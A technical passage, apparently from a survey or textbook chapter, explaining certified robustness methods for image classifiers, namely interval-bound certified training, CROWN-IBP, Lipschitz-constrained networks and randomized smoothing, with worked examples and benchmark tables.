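Networks that were not trained to be verified are the hardest to verify, because their bounds get looser with every layer. For example, a network might have layers of 100 ReLU units, with weights of +0.1 or −0.1 in random order. If each unit's output can vary by $r$ on either side of its midpoint, interval arithmetic, which ignores cancellation, lets each input to the next layer vary by 100 × 0.1 × $r$ = 10$r$ on either side. A ReLU whose input range is centred on zero halves this to 5$r$. Six such layers widen the range by a factor of 5⁶, or 15,625. If the units' effects were independent, they would mostly cancel and the typical change would not grow.

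Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) confirm in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that adversarial training usually leaves certified accuracy low for every common relaxation. Engineers who want proofs that take little compute therefore either put the bound into the training loss or build the network from layers whose sensitivity they know in advance.

### Training on the bound

The first approach is certified training, which minimises a proved upper bound on the worst-case loss. The simplest version uses interval bounds. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made it work on larger networks than earlier methods could handle. For each training image, one step goes as follows:

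1. Follow the box of allowed inputs through the network with interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper bound on every score.
2. Write down a worst-case list of scores $\hat z$, with the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss $\ell$ once on the actual scores $z$ and once on $\hat z$.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce a mixture of the two:

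$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y).$$

Cross-entropy rises when the correct score falls or another score rises, so the loss on the worst-case scores, $\ell(\hat z, y)$, is at least as large as the loss at any allowed perturbation. A low enough value therefore proves that the network is robust at that input, which a low loss in adversarial training does not. If $\ell(\hat z, y)$ is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the correct class has a probability above one half even with the worst-case scores, so no perturbation within ε can change the answer.

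Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound without extra computation by combining the last linear layer with the subtraction of the scores and bounding the difference directly. Suppose the last hidden unit has an output $a$ between 1 and 2, the correct score is $3a$ and the other score is $2a$. Bounding the scores separately gives ranges of 3 to 6 and 2 to 4, which allow a margin as low as −1. But the margin is $3a - 2a = a$, which is at least 1.

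Training starts at ε = 0, where $\hat z = z$ and the loss is the ordinary one, and slowly raises ε to its target while κ falls from 1 to ½. Gowal and colleagues found the gradual increase of ε necessary. A plausible reason is that an untrained network's bounds are so wide at full ε that the easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink all the weights, which leaves a network that gives nearly the same output for every input. The target can also exceed the ε used in the final test. Their best MNIST network when tested at ε = 0.3 was trained at ε = 0.4.

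### How the network adapts to a loose bound

Interval bounds are loose on ordinary networks, but they work here because training changes the network to tighten them. A network that relies on cancellation has wide intervals and a high loss, so training reduces this reliance. In a toy problem with two inputs, Gowal and colleagues plotted the true set of reachable outputs next to the interval box. The box was far too large at first but fitted much more closely by the end of training.

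An exact mixed-integer solver, given ten minutes per image, also checked the finished networks. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.6% of the test images and the solver certified 32.0%. At 2/255 the figures were 44.1% and 50.0%, so the network had adapted less completely to the interval bounds at the smaller radius. Interval training is also fast. One pass through the MNIST training set took 3.5 seconds for a small network, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for seven-step adversarial training and two minutes for an earlier certified method based on linear programs.

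Training a network to avoid cancellation makes it less accurate, because cancellation is useful for computation. The network certified at 8/255 classified only 49.5% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the same architecture reached 83.3% with ordinary training. On ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, certified accuracy was 6.1% at ε = 1/255, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 51.2% to 16.0%. Such a loss is not inevitable in principle, since Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks with tight interval bounds can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. But they proved only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them in a network of practical size.

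### CROWN-IBP

Linear bounds such as CROWN account for cancellation, so they should give a better training signal while the intervals are still wide. However, CROWN needs a backward pass for every hidden unit, which takes too much computation to repeat at each training step. CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang, Chen and colleagues published in 2020, computes the ranges of the hidden units with interval arithmetic and runs the backward pass only once, from the outputs.

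The full method then combines the resulting bound on the margin with the plain interval bound:

$$\beta\, m_{\text{linear}} + (1-\beta)\, m_{\text{interval}}.$$

The interval bound and the tighter bound are both valid lower bounds, so any weighted average of them is valid too. Training starts with all the weight on the tighter bound (β = 1), when the interval bound is too loose to be much use, and ends with all of it on the interval bound (β = 0). This combination often certifies more images than interval training alone. Keeping β at 1 throughout does worse, which is odd because it uses the tighter bound.

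### Why do looser bounds often train better?

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness separately, on an MNIST network with standard training, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, where a higher value means a tighter relaxation. The last two columns show certified accuracy after training, for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

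| Bound used in training | Tightness | Loss has jumps | Highly sensitive to weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | no | no | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable units, exact lines for stable ones) | 1.76 | yes | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1 | 2.15 | yes | yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ (two parallel lines) | 3.00 | no | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
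| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | yes | 70.2% | out of memory |

The loosest bound gives the best result in both columns. It also did best on all but one of the other combinations of data and network in the study. The exception was one network for clothing images, where it did slightly worse, 40.4% to 41.1%.

If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, it certifies every image that the other certifies on the same network, so the best weights for the looser bound are at least as good under the tighter one. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, but training with it produced a worse network, so the cause must be how gradient descent searches for the weights. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of the loss that make this search harder.

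Interval bounds change continuously with a network's weights, but CROWN's bounds can jump, which can mislead training. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 or 1, depending on which side of zero has the longer range. Take the output $\max(x + w, 0) + 1$, where $x$ is an input between −1 and 1 and $w$ is a single weight. The ReLU's input runs from $w - 1$ to $w + 1$. When $w$ is zero or slightly negative, CROWN picks slope 0 and the lower bound is 1, which is exact. When $w$ is slightly positive, it picks slope 1 and the lower bound is $w$. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as $w$ rises past zero. At $w = 0.01$, the gradient points towards larger $w$, away from the better region just across the jump. A large network has many such jumps because every unstable unit can cause one.

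The second property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction, an interval bound changes piecewise linearly. But the upper line of an unstable ReLU has slope $u/(u-l)$, a ratio whose numerator and denominator both depend on the weights. Each further layer adds up many such ratios and uses the sums to form new ones. In a network with three linear layers of 100 units each, the resulting ratio of polynomials can have a degree of up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

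An experiment with deliberately widened intervals supports the idea that continuity matters. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount. The others widened each interval by a varying, usually smaller amount that jumped as the weights changed. At one setting of the widening, the fixed version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. The version with few jumps certified 81.8% because its intervals were tighter, but one with about the same tightness and a thousand times as many jumps certified only 57.0%.

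The explanation is less successful at ranking the other bounds. CROWN has both faults and DeepZ only one, yet CROWN did slightly better on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP, which has both faults, beat hBox and DeepZ, which have one each. The two properties help explain why intervals do best, but not how much each fault matters, which the researchers say may depend heavily on the data and the network. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but removing one fault usually made another property worse, and none of the repaired versions beat plain intervals.

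### The Lipschitz certificate

The second approach uses a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the whole network instead of computing bounds for each image. Given $L$, a few lines of algebra turn an image's margin into a certified radius.

Let the perturbation δ have an ℓ2 norm of at most $r$, and let $d = F(x+\delta) - F(x)$ be the resulting change in the list of scores. By the definition of $L$, the length of $d$ is at most $Lr$. The difference between the correct score and the score of class $j$ changes by $d_y - d_j$. This is the dot product of $d$ with a list that has +1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, whose length is √2. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

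$$m(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m(x) - \sqrt{2}\,L\,r.$$

The margin therefore stays positive as long as

$$r < \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

In the worst case, the correct score falls by $Lr/\sqrt2$ and its closest rival rises by the same amount. The digit from earlier has a margin of 1.5. If $L = 1$, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 1.06 can change the label, and if $L = 3$, the radius is 0.35. Szegedy and colleagues' layer bounds give an $L$ of about 800,000 for AlexNet. With that value, the same margin would certify a radius of 0.0000013, which is about 3,000 times smaller than the ℓ2 norm of a one-grey-level change to one pixel.

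A similar formula holds for other norms. If the scores and the input are both measured in ℓ∞, each score can move by up to $L\varepsilon$ independently, so the margin can fall by up to $2L\varepsilon$ and the radius is $m/(2L)$.

Brau and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 networks on the same image to show that a large margin alone does not make a network robust. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which drops to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant $L = 1$ has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24. The second margin is thirty times smaller, but it is guaranteed to stay positive over more than three times the distance.

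### Why multiplying the layers' constants usually fails

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives $L$ with little computation. On ordinary networks the product can be far too large, because multiplying them is like assuming that every layer stretches the signal most in the direction that the next layer also stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first value by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the two layers leave the signal unchanged.

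Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, describe further reasons why the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be too large. One layer might compute $y = \max(1000x, 0)$ and the next $\max(-1000y, 0)$. The product of their Lipschitz constants is a million, but the output is always zero. The product also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but can make the product hundreds of times larger. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

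Rescaling the units can undo some of this. For a small MNIST network with a product of 26.8, Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling and lowered the bound to 21.9 in half a minute. Another method, which also uses the fact that a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, lowered it to 17.9 in nearly five minutes. But a better estimate doesn't make a network more robust, and ordinary training does little to keep the decision boundary away from the images.

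The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants becomes a useful bound when the network is designed around it. A layer is 1-Lipschitz if it never moves two inputs farther apart. A stack of such layers has a product of at most 1, however deep it is. If the layers also preserve distances, no layer stretches some directions more than others, so misalignment between layers can't make the bound loose.

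Many of these networks also avoid the plain ReLU, because it maps all negative values to zero and so loses the distances between them. A common substitute, MinMax, takes the units in pairs and outputs the smaller value first, so that (3, −1) becomes (−1, 3). Because it only reorders the numbers, the length of the vector stays the same. Kuang and colleagues replace each value $x$ with the pair $(\cos x, \sin x)$. A small change in $x$ moves this pair by an equal distance, whatever the value of $x$. Trained against the plain product bound, their networks reached a lower loss than four established constructions at most of the limits they tested.

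### Ways to enforce the constraint

The oldest method in wide use is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Engineers estimate that value by power iteration. They start with a random vector, repeatedly multiply it by the matrix and its transpose, and rescale it to length 1 each time. The stretching factor approaches the largest singular value from below. The drawback of spectral normalisation is that it shrinks every direction equally. If a matrix has singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5, they become 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A signal that falls in the weakest direction of ten such layers shrinks by a factor of about a million, and the margin may shrink with it.

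Orthogonal layers avoid this by setting every singular value to 1, so that the matrix only rotates or reflects. A penalty can push weights towards orthogonality during training, but it does not guarantee orthogonality. Most designs therefore train unrestricted numbers and use a formula to convert them into an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, where θ is any square matrix. In two dimensions, $\theta - \theta^\top$ depends on a single number $t$, and the result is a rotation by the angle $t$. Every $t$ gives an orthogonal matrix, so gradient descent can proceed as usual.

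Image networks use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position and are harder to make orthogonal. One solution is to use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and make each matrix orthogonal. This works but slows training. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid convolutions. They prove that a filter acting on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may reverse its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The optimiser updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which a few terms of a power series approximate well. Once per pass through the data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal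 one.

The third method builds the bound into a residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input. An ordinary residual layer $x + g(x)$ can have a constant of 2 even if $g$ has a constant of 1, so ten of them could reach 1,024. The convex potential layer of Meunier and colleagues (2022) instead computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top \max(Wx + b,\, 0).$$

For a fixed set of active units, the layer is a linear map with the matrix $I - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2} W^\top D W$, where $D$ is diagonal with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for the others. The eigenvalues of $W^\top D W$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so the eigenvalues of the full matrix lie between −1 and 1. Because the matrix is also symmetric, it cannot make any vector longer. For example, with a single input, $W = 2$ and $b = 0$, the layer computes $-|x|$. A later version by Araujo and colleagues replaces $\|W\|_2^2$ with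 a diagonal matrix that is quick to calculate exactly, so it needs no power iteration.

### Certifying with one forward pass

Once such a network is trained, its Lipschitz constant is the same for every input, so certifying an answer takes one run of the network, subtracting the second-highest score from the highest, and dividing by √2. This calculation always returns a radius, even for new inputs after deployment, whereas a verifier can run out of time before reaching a result.

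The radius can still be too small to be useful, because scaling down a network's scores lowers both its constant and its margins. Training therefore has to enlarge the margins while maintaining the constraint. For a 1-Lipschitz network and an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the required margin is √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2. A simple method subtracts 0.2 from the correct score before computing the loss, to account for the most an attacker could reduce the margin within that radius. GloRo (Leino et al., 2021) instead adds a "not certified" class whose score is the runner-up's plus 0.2. An answer is certified exactly when this extra class does not have the highest score, so the network can learn to produce certified answers through ordinary classification training.

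### The best certified accuracies

For ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, the better approach depends on the radius. At 2/255, certified training performs best of the methods discussed here. In 2024, De Palma and colleagues used a loss that blends interval bounds with an attack to certify about 63% of test images, with an ordinary accuracy of about 80%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports further gains from training the network to imitate an adversarially trained one, which takes extra computation.

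At 8/255, the same paper calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art". These networks enforce the constraint in ℓ∞ rather than ℓ2. In an ℓ∞-distance network, each unit outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored list of numbers, and that distance can't change by more than the input does. SortNet, a 2022 design by Bohang Zhang and colleagues that extends this idea, certified about 40% of images. Its ordinary accuracy, measured on unperturbed images, was about 55%, nearly 39 points below the 93.6% of the leaderboard record for adversarial training at this radius.

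For ℓ2 perturbations, the best results come from Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt networks, all of which use the certificate derived above.

| Images | ℓ2 radius | Parameters | Generated training images | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 256 million | no | 73.2% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 512 million | yes | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 2 billion | no | 41.2% | 57.0% |
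| ImageNet | 1 | 2 billion | no | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The previous best network on CIFAR-10 without generated images, the block-reflector design of 2025, certified 70.6% at the same radius.

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is small. It allows one colour value to move by 36 grey levels, but if all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move equally, each can move by only 0.65 of a level. Certified accuracies in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are therefore not directly comparable, but an ℓ2 result can be converted into an ℓ∞ one. A perturbation that moves every value by up to 1.95 levels has an ℓ2 norm of at most 108/255. The larger CIFAR-10 network is certified on 55.8% of images at that ℓ2 radius, so it is also provably robust on at least 55.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. This is within about eight points of the certified training result at 2/255, even though the ℓ2 certificate also covers many perturbations outside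 the ℓ∞ limit.

How much accuracy a network loses depends on the radius it is trained for. An older network with almost orthogonal layers, by Prach and Lampert, certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255, while the LipNeXt network trained without generated images certifies 43.3%, but the older network's ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, and raising the radius from 36/255 to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points. Even the network trained for 36/255 is 34 points below the best ordinary ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which reaches 91.0%.

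More data and larger networks have narrowed these gaps. Brau and colleagues report that generated images raised the certified accuracy of earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks by up to eight points. They also cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%, so the data needed for further gains grows quickly. Larger networks also help if there is enough data. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times as wide, and certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers.

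Networks built with certified training have not grown in the same way. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer convolutional network, in line with other recent work. This is partly because of the computation needed for the final proof. These networks usually need a separate verifier to reach their best certified accuracy, while a Lipschitz-bounded network with two billion parameters needs only a forward pass.

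## What guarantee does voting over noisy copies give?

Certified training and Lipschitz layers make proofs easier to compute by restricting the network, but the restriction lowers accuracy. Randomized smoothing instead classifies an input by a vote among the network's answers on noisy copies of it, and the proof is about the result of that vote. The proof uses only the network's answers, so the network can have any size or design.

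Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind, and Li and colleagues improved it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, then gave the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote alone.

### The vote and the radius

Call the original network the base classifier, $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give after one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value:

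$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the winning class has probability $p > \tfrac12$, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $p = 0.9$ the radius is 1.28σ, or 0.64 if σ is 0.5. At $p = 0.5$ it is zero.

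Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a deep network, so a program estimates it:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound that exceeds the true $p$ with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above ½, return the class and the radius that the formula gives for the lower bound. Otherwise abstain.

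The second step needs fresh copies because a class chosen for being frequent in one sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample. Using the lower bound instead of the observed frequency usually reduces the radius only slightly. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897, and the radius is 1.26σ instead of 1.28σ.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud centred on $x$. For a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies of $x+\delta$ form the same cloud shifted by δ. We know only that $f$ returns the winning class, A, on a share $p$ of the first cloud. To prove the guarantee, we have to find the smallest share of the second cloud on which $f$ could return A.

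Imagine an opponent who designs $f$ to make that share as small as possible. The region labelled A must hold a share $p$ of the first cloud, so the opponent fills it with the points that are rarest in the second cloud relative to the first. At a point $z$, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

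which depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of δ. The opponent therefore starts on the side facing away from δ and stops when the region holds a share $p$. The result is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. That boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from $x$. After the shift, the share of A is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

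which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). With $p = 0.9$ and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the share of A to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 50%.

For the opponent's $f$, the answer changes just beyond this radius, so knowing $p$ alone is not enough to guarantee a larger one. This $f$ is a linear classifier, and the formula gives the exact robust radius for any linear classifier with two classes. For other networks, the true radius may be larger. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere, yet the certified radius at one input is arbitrarily close to zero.

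Smoothing is also a form of the Lipschitz certificate. Later work proved that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. So the radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, but the constant comes from the noise rather than the weights.

### The ceiling on the radius

Even if every copy agrees, a finite sample cannot show that $p$ is exactly 1. When all $n$ copies give the same class, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which limits the radius. For α = 0.001 the limits are:

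| Noisy copies | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

At the bottom of the table, using ten times as many copies increases the certified radius by only about half a σ. The practical way to certify a larger radius is to use more noise, which also makes the images harder to classify.

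### Whose certificate is it?

The certificate applies to the vote $g$, not to the base network $f$. Certifying $g$ does not remove the adversarial examples for $f$, so an engineer who certifies the vote but deploys the base network alone has no guarantee. The deployed system has to run the vote on every input.

Prediction needs far fewer copies than certification because it only has to identify the winning class. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments at σ = 0.25, a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can raise these abstention rates by moving inputs toward the edge of the certified radius, where the winning class may have a share only just above one half, too close to a tie to distinguish with few copies. The user may then get no answer, although the certificate still holds because $g$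 is defined by the exact probabilities.

### What "with 99.9% confidence" means

The 99.9% is a probability over the random copies that the program draws for one input. If someone repeated the procedure many times on that input, at most one run in a thousand would return a false certificate. When a certificate is correct, no perturbation within its radius succeeds, so the remaining 0.1% is not the share of perturbations that succeed. The figure also assumes a single run. Someone who runs the procedure ten times and keeps the largest radius can have a failure probability of up to 1%.

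When a system checks many inputs, more than 0.1% of the certificates it issues can be false. Suppose it checks 10,000 inputs and $g$ is robust at only 100 of them. Up to about ten of the other 9,900 could receive false certificates, and these would make up about one in eleven of all certificates issued.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Their correction for false certificates gives, with 99.9% confidence, a true certified accuracy of at least 48.0% on those images. Dividing α by 500 gives the same confidence that all the certificates are right at once. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, this lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

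### Putting a denoiser in front

The vote is useful only if $f$ classifies noisy images well, and ordinary networks do not. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their network on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman et al., 2020) instead places a denoiser before an unchanged pretrained classifier. The proof holds for any $f$, so it still applies when $f$ is the denoiser followed by the classifier.

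With a custom denoiser, this certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71.1% by combining a published diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a published classifier with 88.6% ordinary accuracy, without further training. They denoise each copy using the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, then classify the result. The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 images with 10,000 copies each. The last row gives the 2019 results of Cohen and colleagues with the best σ for each radius.

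| Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| 2019, best σ | 44–67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the ceiling, which for 10,000 copies is 0.8 at σ = 0.25 and 1.6 at σ = 0.5.

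The gain is largest at small radii. At radius 3.0, diffusion denoising certified 13.1% of images, while an earlier method with specially trained networks certified 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model given a very noisy image may add content that was not in the original, sometimes from the wrong class. For the same reason, they denoise in a single step. The usual process takes hundreds of steps and adds fresh noise at each, which produces sharper images that are less faithful to the original. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found on ImageNet that extra random steps systematically lowered ordinary accuracy. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoids this. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it required running the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

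Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, instead adapt the classifier to the denoiser's errors. After one denoising step, the image equals the original plus σ times the error in the denoiser's noise estimate. They use a method similar to projected gradient descent to search for noise that makes this error most damaging, then train the classifier on the results. They report the best certified accuracy so far for ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

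*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains, but they need more scrutiny. Its method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. The paper reports that certification is almost ten times as fast and that the method certifies 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for sampling with the same type of noise. A linear approximation can miss regions where the network errs, so without a bound on the approximation's error, the radius is unproven, as with the CLEVER score.

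### The cost of an answer

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds on a graphics card. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours, which *RRISE* (2026) gives as its reason to look for a faster method. Newer hardware does not help much if the base classifier also grows. The CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 copies per second on a much faster card, so 100,000 copies still take about two minutes.

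### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink with dimension

Smoothing is much weaker against perturbations that change every pixel a little. As with the Lipschitz certificates, an ℓ2 radius of $R$ converts into an ℓ∞ radius of $R/\sqrt d$ for $d$ input values. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is 388. The ℓ2 radius of 1.0, at which 54.3% of ImageNet images were certified, therefore becomes an ℓ∞ radius of two thirds of a grey level. Certifying 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, that radius would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

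Another type of noise might seem to be the answer, but Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that no noise distribution avoids the problem if the certificate has to hold for every base classifier. The noise around $x$ and the noise around any allowed $x+v$ must overlap heavily, or some base classifier could tell them apart and change its vote. The region allowed by an ℓ∞ limit of ε contains at least $d/2$ mutually perpendicular directions in which a perturbation can have a length of about ε√d, and the noise has to be wide in all of them. Adding up these widths by Pythagoras's theorem gives

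$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\eta\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon^2 d^2}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2},$$

where γ is the gap between the top two vote shares above which the answer must be stable. The average variance per input value therefore grows in proportion to $d$. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each value, where the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$.

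The theorem of Blum and colleagues describes how fast the required noise grows with dimension better than it describes how much noise is needed. For the photograph at 8/255 with a gap of 0.5, it requires noise of at least 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale, while Gaussian smoothing would need about 18. Higher resolution can offset the growth. Cohen and colleagues point out that a large image stays recognisable under noise that ruins a small version of it. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so an image enlarged four times in each direction could tolerate a σ four times as large, which matches the fourfold growth in √d. The offset is only partial for real high-resolution images, because they contain new detail as well as repetition.

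*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues with a factor of $1/\sqrt d$ even for ℓ2 radii. The bound multiplies that factor by the typical length of the noise, which for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ is about σ√d, so the dimension cancels and the bound does not shrink as d grows.

### Probabilistic or deterministic?

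For ℓ2 perturbations, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches. The table compares Carlini and colleagues' denoising systems with Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt networks and gives ordinary accuracy in brackets. The smoothing figures for CIFAR-10 come from slightly larger radii (0.25 and 0.5), so they are lower bounds.

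| Images | ℓ2 radius | Smoothing | Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | at least 79.3% (91.2%) | 81.7% (92.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | at least 65.5% (91.2%) | 55.8% (92.7%) |
| ImageNet | 1 | 54.3% (77.1%) | 22.4% (41.0%) |

Smoothing does far better on ImageNet. Its classifier was pretrained on other images, but the extra data does not explain all of its lead. On CIFAR-10, a smoothing system trained only on that data set certified 63.8% at radius 0.5, more than the Lipschitz network certified at the smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.42.

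Hu and colleagues argue for deterministic certificates because they consider even a 0.1% rate of false certificates unacceptable where security depends on the guarantee, and because they consider the thousands of forward passes prohibitive. The first argument is weaker, because the number of copies needed to keep the same ceiling grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the failure probability. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies. The forward passes are harder to avoid. A camera that must react within a tenth of a second can run a Lipschitz network and get a radius with every answer, but it has no time to process 100,000 copies.

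*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) separates the quality of the certificate from the quality of the network, on a task where the network labels every pixel. On the same Lipschitz-bounded network, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to improve on the deterministic certificate, and was then about 2,000 times slower. With an unconstrained network, smoothing was already ahead with 120 copies at one of the radii tested. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from being able to use a more accurate network.

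## How close do attacks and proofs come on the same network?

The certified accuracies of Lipschitz and smoothed networks and the attacked accuracies on the RobustBench leaderboard mostly come from different networks. The difference between two such figures can have three causes: the attack missed adversarial examples, the proof was too loose, or one network really is less robust. Separating these causes requires networks whose true robust radius can be computed by hand or with an exact solver.

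### A network one can solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and the margin

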